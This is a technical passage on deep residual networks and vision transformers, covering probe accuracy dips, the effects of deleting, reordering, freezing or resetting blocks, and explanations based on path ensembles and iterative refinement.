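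The random 32-layer network is a more extreme case. Its weight matrices were square, and a random square matrix is almost always invertible. Its activation function only halved negative values, which is also reversible. With exact arithmetic, one could run all 32 layers backwards and recover every label, even though a probe on the last layer did little better than chance.

Small dips can also come from probing before the rectifier. Without its rectifier, a convolution or fully connected layer computes a linear function of its input, a = Wh + b. A linear probe on a computes Va + c = VWh + (Vb + c), which is also a linear probe on h. The layer's output before the rectifier therefore can't be more linearly separable than its input, and it can be less separable if W discards information. In the small convolutional network that Alain and Bengio trained on MNIST, probe accuracy dipped only at such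 a point, the output of a fully connected layer before its activation function.

Skip connections allow a different kind of recovery. Because the sum y = x + f(x) depends on x directly, the inequality does not limit how much better a classifier can do with y than with f(x) alone. The block's own output, f(x), may have lost nearly all the information about the class while y still contains all of it. The inequality does hold from one sum to the next, because y is computed only from x. So when accuracy dips in probes placed after the additions, the information is still there in a less convenient form, as in a plain network.

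### What a dip does not prove

A residual block can be useful even if a probe on its output f(x), before it is added to the input x, has low accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier on x gets 90% of images right, with ten equally common classes. The block outputs zero for nearly all images, but for half of the misclassified ones it outputs a strong push towards the right class. A probe on f(x) can classify those 5% of images but has to guess the rest, so it scores about 14.5%. The probe curve would therefore drop sharply at this block, even though adding f(x) to x raises accuracy to 95%.

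High probe accuracy can also make a block look more useful than it is. If a residual block adds f(x) = x/2 to its input, a probe on its output scores the same 90% as a probe on its input, but the block has only scaled the signal by 1.5. Deleting it would not change the answers of a linear classifier that directly follows it and has no bias terms.

Vision transformers provide real examples. Each block adds the outputs of two modules to a running sum called the residual stream. The attention module mixes information between image patches, and a small feedforward network widens the features fourfold, applies an activation function and narrows them again. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed eight points in every block of a transformer with 86 million parameters. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and they tested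 it on eleven other datasets. The table gives the best accuracy (%) in any block for five of them.

| Dataset | Feedforward network, after activation | Feedforward output, before addition | Residual stream, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 80.20 | 70.85 | 77.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.75 | 60.92 | 69.63 |
| Flowers102 | 91.64 | 95.23 | 96.62 |
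| Sketch (drawings) | 34.90 | 28.45 | 32.99 |

On all eleven datasets, probe accuracy was 1.4 to 8.7 points lower on the feedforward output than on the stream after the addition. These blocks are the best ones and are not idle, so low accuracy before the addition is normal in this network and cannot by itself identify a bypassed layer.

Probe accuracy is not low at every point inside a block. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that in a larger vision transformer, with 307 million parameters, probes on the activations inside the last feedforward network averaged 68.2% accuracy over 18 datasets, compared with 66.0% for probes on the final residual stream. Some differences also come from fitting the probes. The feedforward output is a linear function of the activations, so it should not be more linearly separable, yet its probe did better on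 CIFAR-10 and Flowers102. The probe on the activations had four times as many features and may have overfitted.

The ResNet drops are still informative, because Richter and colleagues probed every block in the same way and accuracy fell only in the late blocks. In the early blocks, f(x) alone separated the classes about as well as the sum did. The late blocks therefore differ from the early ones, but they could be doing nothing or making small corrections to nearly finished features.

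Two further measurements would tell these cases apart. The first compares a probe on x with a probe on x + f(x), to see whether the block makes the classes more separable. The second is the network's accuracy after the block is deleted. If neither the probe accuracy nor the network's accuracy changes, "bypassed" is a fair description of that block. Deletion is needed even when the two probes agree, as the toy network with the rotation illustrates. If a dip in probe accuracy persists after x is added back, the next step is a stronger probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes starting with a linear decoder and adding capacity, with shuffled targets as a control for what a large decoder can fit without any real structure. If the dip disappears as the probe gets stronger, it reflects a change of format.

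Richter and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with some of its skip connections disabled. Without the last of the four skip connections they numbered, accuracy averaged 83.39% over ten runs, compared with 83.16% over eight runs with all of them in place. Late layers can apparently pass the features on themselves when there is no way around them. The drops in probe accuracy would then reflect what the layers learned to do when a skip connection was available, not an inability to preserve the signal. Removing every skip connection, however, cut accuracy from 84.61% to 79.05%.

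### Dips in newer networks

Dips also occur outside the late layers of small-image classifiers. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, studied ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier with 350 million parameters. Its probe accuracy dipped slightly at 20% to 30% of the depth and again at about 80%, and for some classes it fell and spiked erratically. Transformers changed more smoothly.

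A second measurement, which used no probe, showed the same pattern. Mahaut and Baroni found each image's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how near that neighbour was at another, scaling the result so that 0 means the same neighbours and 1 means unrelated ones. With a middle layer of ConvNeXt as the starting point, the score was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The rise at layer 6 persisted when the sample size changed, so it is unlikely to be noise. Underused late layers cannot easily explain a dip this early in the network. ConvNeXt also has skip connections, so the natural check would be to probe before and after the additions.

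Probe accuracy can also dip when the probes predict something other than the class. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) probes a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, for the distance to each part of a scene. The score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of a specialised model's estimate. It fell from 0.71 to 0.66 near layer 8 and later recovered to 0.76. The probes were small networks of identical capacity at every layer, so neither a change in probe size nor a restriction to linear probes explains the dip. The paper also probes the residual stream separately from the accumulated feedforward outputs, and zeroes individual modules' outputs to measure the effect on later layers.

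## Residual networks that keep working when blocks are deleted

Low probe accuracy on a block's output doesn't show whether the network needs that block. Deleting the block tests this more directly, at least for the network as trained. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from residual networks, first one at a time and then in groups, and also shuffled them. The networks still performed surprisingly well. Veit and colleagues proposed that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. Others have since explained the same results differently.

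### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues' main test network had 110 layers, with 54 blocks of two convolutions each. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without preparing it for missing blocks, then deleted one block at a time and measured the test error. Only deleting the downsampling blocks, which shrink the grid at the start of a new stage, made a noticeable difference, and even then the damage was modest. A 200-layer network with 66 blocks behaved similarly on ImageNet, though its downsampling blocks mattered more. A 15-layer VGG network fell to chance accuracy when they deleted any single layer.

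When Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks from the 110-layer network, the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It went from about 6% for the intact network to about 20% with ten blocks gone, and performance dropped severely with twenty gone. They describe the loss up to ten blocks as slight, although the error had roughly tripled by then. The network can spare almost any one block but not many together, and the same is true of resetting layers.

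They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of matching size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for the original order and about 0 for a random one. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder, and many reorderings raised it only a little. This is more surprising than the deletion result because some blocks now received features from blocks that had come after them in training.

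### Counting the paths

Veit and colleagues explained these results by counting the routes a signal can take. In a network of three blocks,

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀), y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁), y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂).

At each block the signal can go through the layers or around them, which gives 2³ = 8 paths. If every block were linear, the output would be a sum of eight terms, one for each path:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁y₀ + f₂y₀ + f₃y₀ + f₂f₁y₀ + f₃f₁y₀ + f₃f₂y₀ + f₃f₂f₁y₀.

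One path skips all three blocks, three paths use one block, three use two, and one uses all three. Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain f₂ and leaves the other four unchanged. A VGG network has only one path at the level of layers, so any deletion breaks it.

Real blocks contain rectifiers, so f₃(a + b) generally differs from f₃(a) + f₃(b), and the output doesn't split into eight separate parts. The gradient does. If Fᵢ is the Jacobian of the layers in block i, the gradient at the input is

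(I + F₁)ᵀ(I + F₂)ᵀ(I + F₃)ᵀ g₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives exactly eight terms. Even here the paths are not independent networks, because each Jacobian depends on the features that the whole network has produced.

A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. The number that use exactly x blocks is C(54, x), the number of ways to choose x blocks out of 54. The average path uses 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths use between 19 and 35. After d blocks are gone, a path survives only if all its blocks are among the remaining n − d, so the surviving share of paths of length x is

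C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

For n = 54, d = 10 and x = 10, the surviving share is C(44, 10) / C(54, 10) = 2,481,256,778 / 23,930,713,170, or about 10%. For x = 27, it is about 0.04%. The table shows the share (%) for other cases.

| Blocks on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.7 | 34.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 81.5 | 10.4 | 0.55 |
| 17 | 68.5 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 27 | 50.0 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |

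Deletion therefore destroys long paths far more than short ones. Over all lengths, ten deletions leave one path in 1,024. (Veit and colleagues put the figure at roughly one in a million, which seems to be a slip.)

The formula depends on how many blocks are deleted but not on which ones. Path counting alone therefore predicts that every block matters equally, so it cannot explain why the downsampling blocks mattered more.

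### Which paths carry the gradient

If long paths contribute little, losing them should do little harm. To test whether they do contribute little, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained 54-block network. On the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the layers of k randomly chosen blocks and through only the skip connections of the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k and found that the size of the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

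They then multiplied the average gradient size for each path length by the number of paths of that length. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers) contributed almost all of the total, though they make up only 0.45% of all paths. A simple model reproduces this range. If each block on a path multiplies the gradient by a factor r, paths of length x contribute in proportion to C(54, x)rˣ, which peaks near 54r/(1 + r). Setting r ≈ 0.26 puts the peak at 11 blocks, the middle of the range, and about 95% of the total between 5 and 17 blocks.

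Multiplying the gradient size per path by the number of paths assumes that the gradients from different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, the squared sizes would add, and with r = 0.26 the peak would move to about three blocks, so short paths dominate in both cases. A more serious limitation is that the gradients were measured in a network that had finished training, while the conclusion is about training itself.

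In a second experiment, Veit and colleagues trained the network from scratch, using a new random sample of 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch. Paths during training averaged 11.5 blocks and could not exceed 23. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained in full, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by containing short paths, not by carrying gradients through their whole depth.

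The experiment shows that training does not need the long paths. Each block took part in about 43% of the batches, so training still updated all 54. The result therefore doesn't show that the network needs only 23 blocks. A network with only 23 blocks would probably do worse, since He and colleagues found that residual networks with 21 or 27 blocks made more errors than the one with 54.

### Refining one shared estimate

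Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) objected in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the ensemble interpretation doesn't explain how a block can still work when deletions change its input. The reordering experiment strengthens this objection, because reordering creates paths that the network never used in training, and the ensemble interpretation gives no reason to expect untrained paths to work.

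They propose instead that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate, and each later block improves it a little. If one block is missing, the next still receives the kind of input it was trained on, only slightly less accurate. Two swapped blocks still refine the same features, just in a different order. Each new stage estimates a new set of features, which would explain why the downsampling blocks are harder to remove.

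Greff and colleagues turned this into a testable condition. Let aₖ be the value of a feature after block k and A the value it is converging to. The estimate should be right on average at every block, so

E[aₖ − A] = 0,

where E is the average over images. Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next shows that each block's own output must average zero. They checked the condition on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with the 50-layer network of He and colleagues. In the first three of its four stages the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage, which has only three blocks, the intermediate values were too low.

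This is fairly weak support. Batch normalization already tends to keep the average output of a block near zero, as Greff and colleagues acknowledge. If they used the final output of each stage as A, which seems likely, the spread also had to reach zero by the last block, whatever the blocks were doing. They also show the nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter in the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. After the first block, three were light sources and six were shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter seemed to become more selective without changing what it detected.

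Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tested the idea more directly. If h is the input to a block and F(h) its output before the addition, then for small F(h) the loss 𝓛 is approximately

𝓛(h + F(h)) ≈ 𝓛(h) + F(h) · ∂𝓛/∂h.

Training lowers the loss, so it favours blocks that make the last term negative. Such a block moves the features in a direction that reduces the loss, much as a step of gradient descent moves the weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between F(h) and the gradient in four residual networks on CIFAR-10. It was consistently negative, and more so in later blocks, reaching about −0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network. That is about six times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in that block's 4,096-dimensional feature space, which is about 0.016.

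They also repeated the deletion experiment on four networks. In the 110-layer network and a wide network with 12 blocks, deleting any single block had no drastic effect. The other two networks had no convolution on the main path after the first layer. One kept a 32 × 32 grid through all ten of its blocks, and the other had 30 blocks and shrank the grid by average pooling, which has no weights. In both, deleting one of the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later blocks had little effect. The first blocks also changed the features most, adding an output up to twice the size of their input.

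Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that some part of the network has to build new features. Convolutions between stages can do this, but in a network without them, the first blocks have to. So the tolerance to deletion that Veit and colleagues found does not extend to every block in every residual network. The number of paths removed cannot explain the difference, because deleting any block, including the first, removes exactly half of them.

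Late blocks changed few answers. When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the network's own final classifier after each block in the last stage, accuracy rose only very gradually. They also examined borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, overall accuracy hardly changed, but a substantial share of the images that were borderline at one block were corrected by the next.

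If the last block refines an estimate, applying the block repeatedly might refine the estimate further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied it 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the features from growing out of control. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on the borderline test images, which numbered about 51 on average. That is about five more correct answers among the 10,000 test images, and test loss increased. The refinement seems real, but there was almost nothing left to refine at this depth.

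Blocks that do the same job should also be able to share weights. In each stage of the 110-layer network, Jastrzębski and colleagues made all blocks from the fifth onward share one set of weights. The features exploded at the start of training and the results were poor. When each block kept its own batch normalization, the error was 6.62% with about 570,000 weights. A 38-layer network with about as many weights had an error of 6.99%, and the ordinary 110-layer network, with three times as many, had an error of 6.13%. The late blocks apparently do overlapping but not identical work.

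The two readings are partly compatible, since short paths can carry the gradient while the blocks refine a shared estimate. But the refinement reading explains more of the deletion results, including which blocks matter. Under that reading, a block may have been correcting a few difficult images even if deleting it seems harmless.

### Training with blocks missing

Shortly before the deletion experiments, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, had proposed skipping blocks at random during training. For each batch, block l of L keeps its layers with probability

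pₗ = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L),

and otherwise passes its input on through the skip connection. With p_L = 0.5, the first block almost always takes part and the last one takes part half the time. In the 110-layer network about 40 of the 54 blocks are active on average. At test time all blocks are active, and the network multiplies each block's output by its pₗ. The table gives the test error (%), or validation error for ImageNet.

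| Dataset | Layers | Ordinary training | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 6.41 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1202 | 6.67 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 27.76 | 24.98 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 152 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet | 152 | 21.78 | 21.98 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 110 to 1202 layers raised the error under ordinary training but lowered it under stochastic depth. This is evidence against the simplest form of the redundancy explanation, in which surplus layers cannot help however they are trained.

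It is harder to say what stochastic depth changed. Huang and colleagues suggested that training shorter networks keeps the gradients stronger, and they found larger gradients in the first block throughout training. They also suggested that the method trains an implicit ensemble of 2ᴸ networks. Randomly skipping blocks also counteracts overfitting, which He and colleagues had blamed for the poor result of their 1202-layer network. Any of these effects could explain the results in the table. The method did not help on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this much harder task could benefit from a network with more than 152 layers.

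Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which skips blocks during training. It was only slightly more resilient than an ordinarily trained network, mainly at the downsampling blocks, so ordinary training had already produced most of the tolerance. Their own 23-block experiment did not significantly improve accuracy, whereas stochastic depth did. One possible reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues skipped late blocks more often than early ones, which they found worked better than skipping all blocks at the same rate.

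### Later tests of the ensemble reading

Some theoretical work supports the ensemble reading for idealised networks. Training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, showed that the kernel of a convolutional ResNet resembles a weighted combination of kernels for plain convolutional networks of different depths. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) derives a kernel for a network with b skip connections that combines 2ᵇ kernels, one for each combination of kept and skipped blocks. But because the kernel doesn't change during training, we can infer little from these results about the features that trained blocks have learned.

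Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, accepted the ensemble picture but argued that the ensemble changes during training. They analysed a simplified residual network with p layers, in which paths of length r are weighted in proportion to C(p − 1, r − 1)βʳ. In a deep network, this weighting peaks near r = pβ/(1 + β), the same form as in the gradient calculation above. β grows with the scale of the network's weights. With common starting weights, β is below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate. As training increases the scale, longer paths gain influence.

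In a 10-layer network trained to distinguish 50 clusters of random points, the scaling factors in batch normalization grew as the theory predicts. This evidence is weak because the experiment is small and the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that Littwin and Wolf say do not hold in practice. They also point out that the ease of training through short paths does not explain why deep residual networks are more accurate than actual ensembles of standard networks.

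De and Smith attributed the dominance of short paths to batch normalization, a cause they note Veit and colleagues had not identified. At the start of training, batch normalization keeps each block's share of the variance small, at about 1/(b + 1) for block b. If the blocks are treated as linear, these shares add up to the average number of blocks on a path, weighted by variance. That average is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55 ≈ 3.6 for a network of 54 blocks and only about 5.8 for one of 500.

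They also trained networks without batch normalization in which each block and its skip connection counted equally, dividing every sum by √2 to keep the signal from growing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.4% at 16 layers to 88.9% at 100, and the 1000-layer network failed to train. When they instead multiplied each block's output by a learned number that started at 1/√d, where d is the number of blocks, the 100-layer and 1000-layer networks both reached 94.2%. This supports the claim that very deep residual networks need to start out dominated by short paths, but it doesn't show whether the trained network works as an ensemble.

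Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble interpretation by adding paths without adding depth. Each of their blocks adds the outputs of several parallel functions to its input. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two versions of the 110-layer ResNet, with the same number of weights, had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. Abdi and Nahavandi took this as support for the ensemble interpretation.

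They also tested an 8-layer network with 23 functions per block, again with the same number of weights, and its error was 7.37%. Its three blocks contain 69 functions and therefore 2⁶⁹ paths, compared with 2⁶⁰ in the 14-layer network and 2⁵⁴ in the 110-layer one. The network with the most paths did worst, so the number of paths does not predict accuracy. Abdi and Nahavandi concluded that parallel functions help only above some minimum depth. A block with many parallel functions is also wider, so the experiment may show only that width can replace much of the depth on CIFAR-10.

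Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017), in *DiracNets*, reached a similar view using networks without explicit skip connections. Their wider 28-layer plain network matched a 1001-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their parameterization of the filter weights borrows from ResNet, so training may still have benefited from something like a skip connection. The 50-layer plain network that Zhang and colleagues improved with tailored rectifiers came within two percentage points of its residual counterpart on ImageNet. Both plain networks send the signal along a single chain of layers, so high accuracy does not require many paths, even if having many makes deep networks much easier to train.

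## Layers that can be reset to their initial weights

Resetting a layer is milder than deleting it because a reset removes only what the layer gained in training. Zhang and colleagues saved each network's weights before training and after every epoch, so they could reset a layer to its initial weights or to its weights after any epoch.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the network and ambient if resetting it does almost no harm. (The 2022 journal version of their paper uses "robust" instead of "ambient".) They set no numerical threshold because the contrast between the two kinds was sharp in the networks they studied.

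### Starting weights and fresh random weights

Fresh random weights can do more damage than a reset, because the other layers trained alongside the original ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that the final classifier of a residual network tolerated a reset to its initial weights but not fresh random weights. The classifier scores each class by taking the dot product of the features and that class's row of weights. Gradient descent can raise the score by moving the features towards the row, so the features may end up aligned with rows that are still close to their random starting values. In that case, a reset does little harm. A fresh row of 512 random weights typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the old one, so the features would be almost unrelated to the new row.

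In residual networks, by contrast, blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks. If the residual branch's output f(x) is small compared with x, it hardly matters what f computes, and replacing its weights is close to deleting the block.

### Where the critical layers are

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical and the late ones ambient. In the small fully connected network trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. In residual networks, the critical blocks tended to be the first block of each stage. That block changes the size of the feature map, so its skip connection cannot pass the input on unchanged. Deleting these blocks also did the most damage in the experiments of Veit and colleagues.

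The number of ambient layers depended on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. Zhang and colleagues found that in fully connected networks on MNIST, the layers after the first tolerated a reset better as the network got wider. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10. In smaller residual networks such as ResNet18, many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet.

This fits the redundancy explanation, which predicts that a larger network has more layers to spare and a harder task leaves fewer. The result for width may have another cause, though. In theoretical work on extremely wide networks, each weight moves only slightly during training, so resetting a layer would change little even if the layer were doing useful work. This alternative does not affect the comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

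### Frozen blocks and removed blocks

Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks from scratch in two ways. In one, they kept every block except the first in each stage frozen at its random starting weights and trained everything else. In the other, they left those blocks out. The table gives error rates (%). The "one block reset" column gives the average and standard deviation over the same blocks.

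| Dataset | Network | Whole network | Blocks removed | Blocks frozen | One block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.23 | 11.74 | 9.77 ± 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.23 | 9.21 | 8.87 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.23 | 9.17 | 8.74 ± 0.39 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 41.50 | 44.36 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 41.50 | 36.03 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
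| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 41.50 | 35.75 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

The error with blocks removed is the same at all three depths because the shortened networks are identical. ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 have 16, 33 and 50 three-layer blocks, and they differ only in how many blocks each stage contains. The third stage, for example, has 6, 23 and 36 respectively. Keeping only the first block of each stage leaves four blocks and 14 layers in every case.

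The frozen networks show how much of the accuracy gain comes from adding blocks and how much from training them. On ImageNet, the 46 extra blocks of ResNet152 lower the error by 9.76 points, from 41.50% to 31.74%. Adding the blocks with random weights accounts for 5.75 of those points, and training them accounts for the other 4.01. For ResNet101, adding the blocks lowers the error by 5.47 points and training them by another 3.25. Zhang and colleagues infer that the frozen layers' random projections, followed by the rectifier, are needed for accuracy. This is plausible, since a random convolution still combines neighbouring positions in new ways, and the trained blocks can learn to use the results.

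ResNet50 does not fit this account. With its 12 frozen blocks, the network did worse than with no extra blocks, by about 2.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-10. It is unclear why a few random blocks do harm when many help.

On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks did as well without the blocks as with them frozen, and training the blocks improved the networks by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. The redundancy explanation therefore fits the CIFAR-10 results well, but on ImageNet it fits only the results of resetting one block at a time.

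### Why harmless resets fail together

When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient blocks of ResNet152 at once on CIFAR-10, the network performed badly. The same happened when they reset every layer after the first in a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers of 256 units, although the network tolerated resetting any one of those layers alone. ResNet18 tolerated the joint reset relatively well, but it has only four ambient blocks.

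This is partly because small losses add up. Resetting one block of ResNet152 raises the CIFAR-10 error by 0.20 points on average. If 46 such losses added up, the error would rise by about nine points, roughly doubling.

Two layers that can each be reset alone may not be resettable together, because their contributions can overlap. Suppose an image needs a score of at least 0.5 for its correct class, and each of two layers adds 1 to that score. Resetting either layer leaves a score of 1, so the image is still classified correctly, but resetting both leaves 0 and causes an error. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, give the same reasoning for translation networks. They could disable three or four unimportant components together without loss, but disabling more did significant harm.

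Zhang and colleagues then reset only some of the ambient layers. In the MNIST network, resetting two out of every three worked slightly better than resetting them all, and resetting every other layer worked well. The alternating pattern also worked for ResNet152, so about half of the layers could be reset at once.

Resetting every other block halves the number of disturbances. It also leaves a trained block after each reset one, which may bring the features back towards what later layers expect. Zhang and colleagues did not test that effect on the features, but one comparison supports it. On ResNet50, limiting the reset to the first and last stages, which have few blocks, helped slightly, but resetting every other block helped more. The spacing of the resets therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

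Joint resets probably also explain why accuracy fell so badly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the late layers of VGG-19, even though their weights had moved little. Masarczyk and colleagues apparently reset roughly the last eleven layers together, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who found that late VGG layers are ambient, reset one layer at a time. Both results can hold if each layer made a small contribution that the other layers could compensate for.

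Masarczyk and colleagues also found that the number of independent directions in the late layers' features fell to about the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. A small early change to the weights can therefore reorganise the features.

### How far the weights moved

If weak gradients made layers ambient, those layers should have moved less from their starting weights than the critical ones. Zhang and colleagues found no such relation in their MNIST network, but the results for larger networks are more mixed.

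In VGG16, the root-mean-square change per weight was smaller in the ambient late layers, as the explanation predicts, but the largest change to any single weight was large. In ResNet50 without batch normalization, critical layers had moved only slightly further than ambient ones, and with batch normalization and weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at each step) the relation was unclear. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, measured each layer's weight change in a ResNet18 by the most that change could stretch any input. This measure did not separate critical from non-critical layers either.

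The distance a layer's weights move during training can be a misleading measure of how much its function changes. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.0625 stretch a typical input by a factor of about 1.4 before the rectifier. If training adds a change that acts on a single direction and stretches it fivefold, that change is only about 0.01 per weight when spread over all 262,144 weights, or 16% of the standard deviation. Yet inputs along that direction now come out more than three times as long as before, which is important if the direction separates two classes. A large change has no effect if it acts only on directions that never occur in the layer's inputs.

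ResNet50 also provides direct evidence against weak gradients as the explanation for ambient layers. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with batch normalization and weight decay, resetting many of its layers to their weights after the first epoch hurt performance more than resetting them to their initial weights. On CIFAR-10, some layers were much further from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training. These layers moved far and then came back, so a lack of training signal can't be why they were ambient. On ImageNet, the link between this distance and the effect of resetting was less clear.

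Wang and Tu checked for poor training signals in a translation transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. They measured how much each component's Jacobian stretches or shrinks a signal, where a value near 1 means the signal passes almost unchanged. Components of the same type had nearly identical values in every layer, although some were important and others were not. For example, the encoder's feedforward networks had values between 1.32 and 1.34 in all six layers for English to German. Wang and Tu conclude that deficient training does not explain why some components are unimportant.

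Wang and Tu's evidence is weaker for the decoder's self-attention modules, where each word of the translation draws on the words before it. These were the least important type of component, and their importance values fell from 0.93 in the lowest layer to 0.15 in the highest. Wang and Tu attribute the difference to the masking that hides later words, but these modules could still carry weak signals.

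Networks trained on more data had fewer unimportant components, which again suggests that the number of important components depends on how much there is to learn. A network trained from scratch without the seven least important components had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 27.60, against 27.56 for the full network. For English to French, the score fell slightly, from 40.75 to 40.40.

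### Module criticality

Fully resetting a layer gives only one measurement for that layer. Chatterji and colleagues instead measured how far they could move each module (a single convolution or fully connected layer) back towards its starting weights before the network failed. In their ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, a convolution in the first block of the second stage was critical, while resetting most other modules had little effect. The pattern was similar when they changed the optimiser or the initialisation method.

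Let θ⁰ be a module's starting weights and θᶠ its final weights. The weights

θ⁰ + α(θᶠ − θ⁰)

are the final ones when α = 1 and the starting ones when α = 0. Chatterji and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to these weights and keep all other modules as trained. The module's criticality is the smallest value of

α² ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a threshold, with α and σ both between 0 and 1. In their experiments the threshold was 10%. Criticality is low if the module can return most of the way to its start and tolerates a lot of noise there.

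Suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10 from their initial weights, so distance alone would rank them equally. One can go back to α = 0.1 with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. The other can go back only to α = 0.8 with noise of 0.05, which gives 0.64 × 100 / 0.0025 = 25,600.

Chatterji and colleagues proved that a quantity closely related to criticality, summed over a network's modules, limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The proof assumes that moving weights back toward their initial values and adding noise does not improve test accuracy. They then tested whether the sum of the criticalities predicts this gap for nine networks on CIFAR-10. The sum ranked 28 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly, a Kendall's tau of 0.55, compared with 0.38 for distance from the initial weights and 0.16 for the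 number of weights.

The advantage is modest. The nine networks include two fully connected ones with very large gaps, which account for 14 of the correct pairs. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly. It also ranked four versions of ResNet18 that differed only in width in exactly the reverse order, because the wider networks had higher criticality but smaller gaps. Criticality is better evidence about which modules matter within one network than about which of two networks is better.

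### Other training recipes

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments without batch normalization or weight decay, because both can change the weights or features for reasons unrelated to the task. This made the networks considerably less accurate, with ResNet152's error on ImageNet rising from 22.6% to about 32%. They therefore repeated the single-layer resets on VGG16 with weight decay and on ResNet50 with both techniques, and the contrast between critical and ambient layers remained pronounced. The numbers for frozen and removed blocks come only from networks trained without either technique.

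The most thorough later test shows that the training recipe affects which layers are critical. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet50 networks with the same design and essentially the same ImageNet training images. They gave one layer at a time fresh random weights, left batch normalization unchanged, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed on 10,000 images. A score of 0% means no change. Results for a few layers varied greatly with the random draw, so they averaged the results of three draws.

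The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in every network, but no layer was dispensable in all of them. One late convolution in the third stage scored 36% on average and 95% in a network whose training images were mixed with complex patterns. Modern training recipes, which often run longer, made the early layers more critical and the deeper ones less so, while raising accuracy from about 76% to as much as 80%. This suggests that the deeper layers were not idle because training had stopped too soon, since better and longer training should then have made them more critical.

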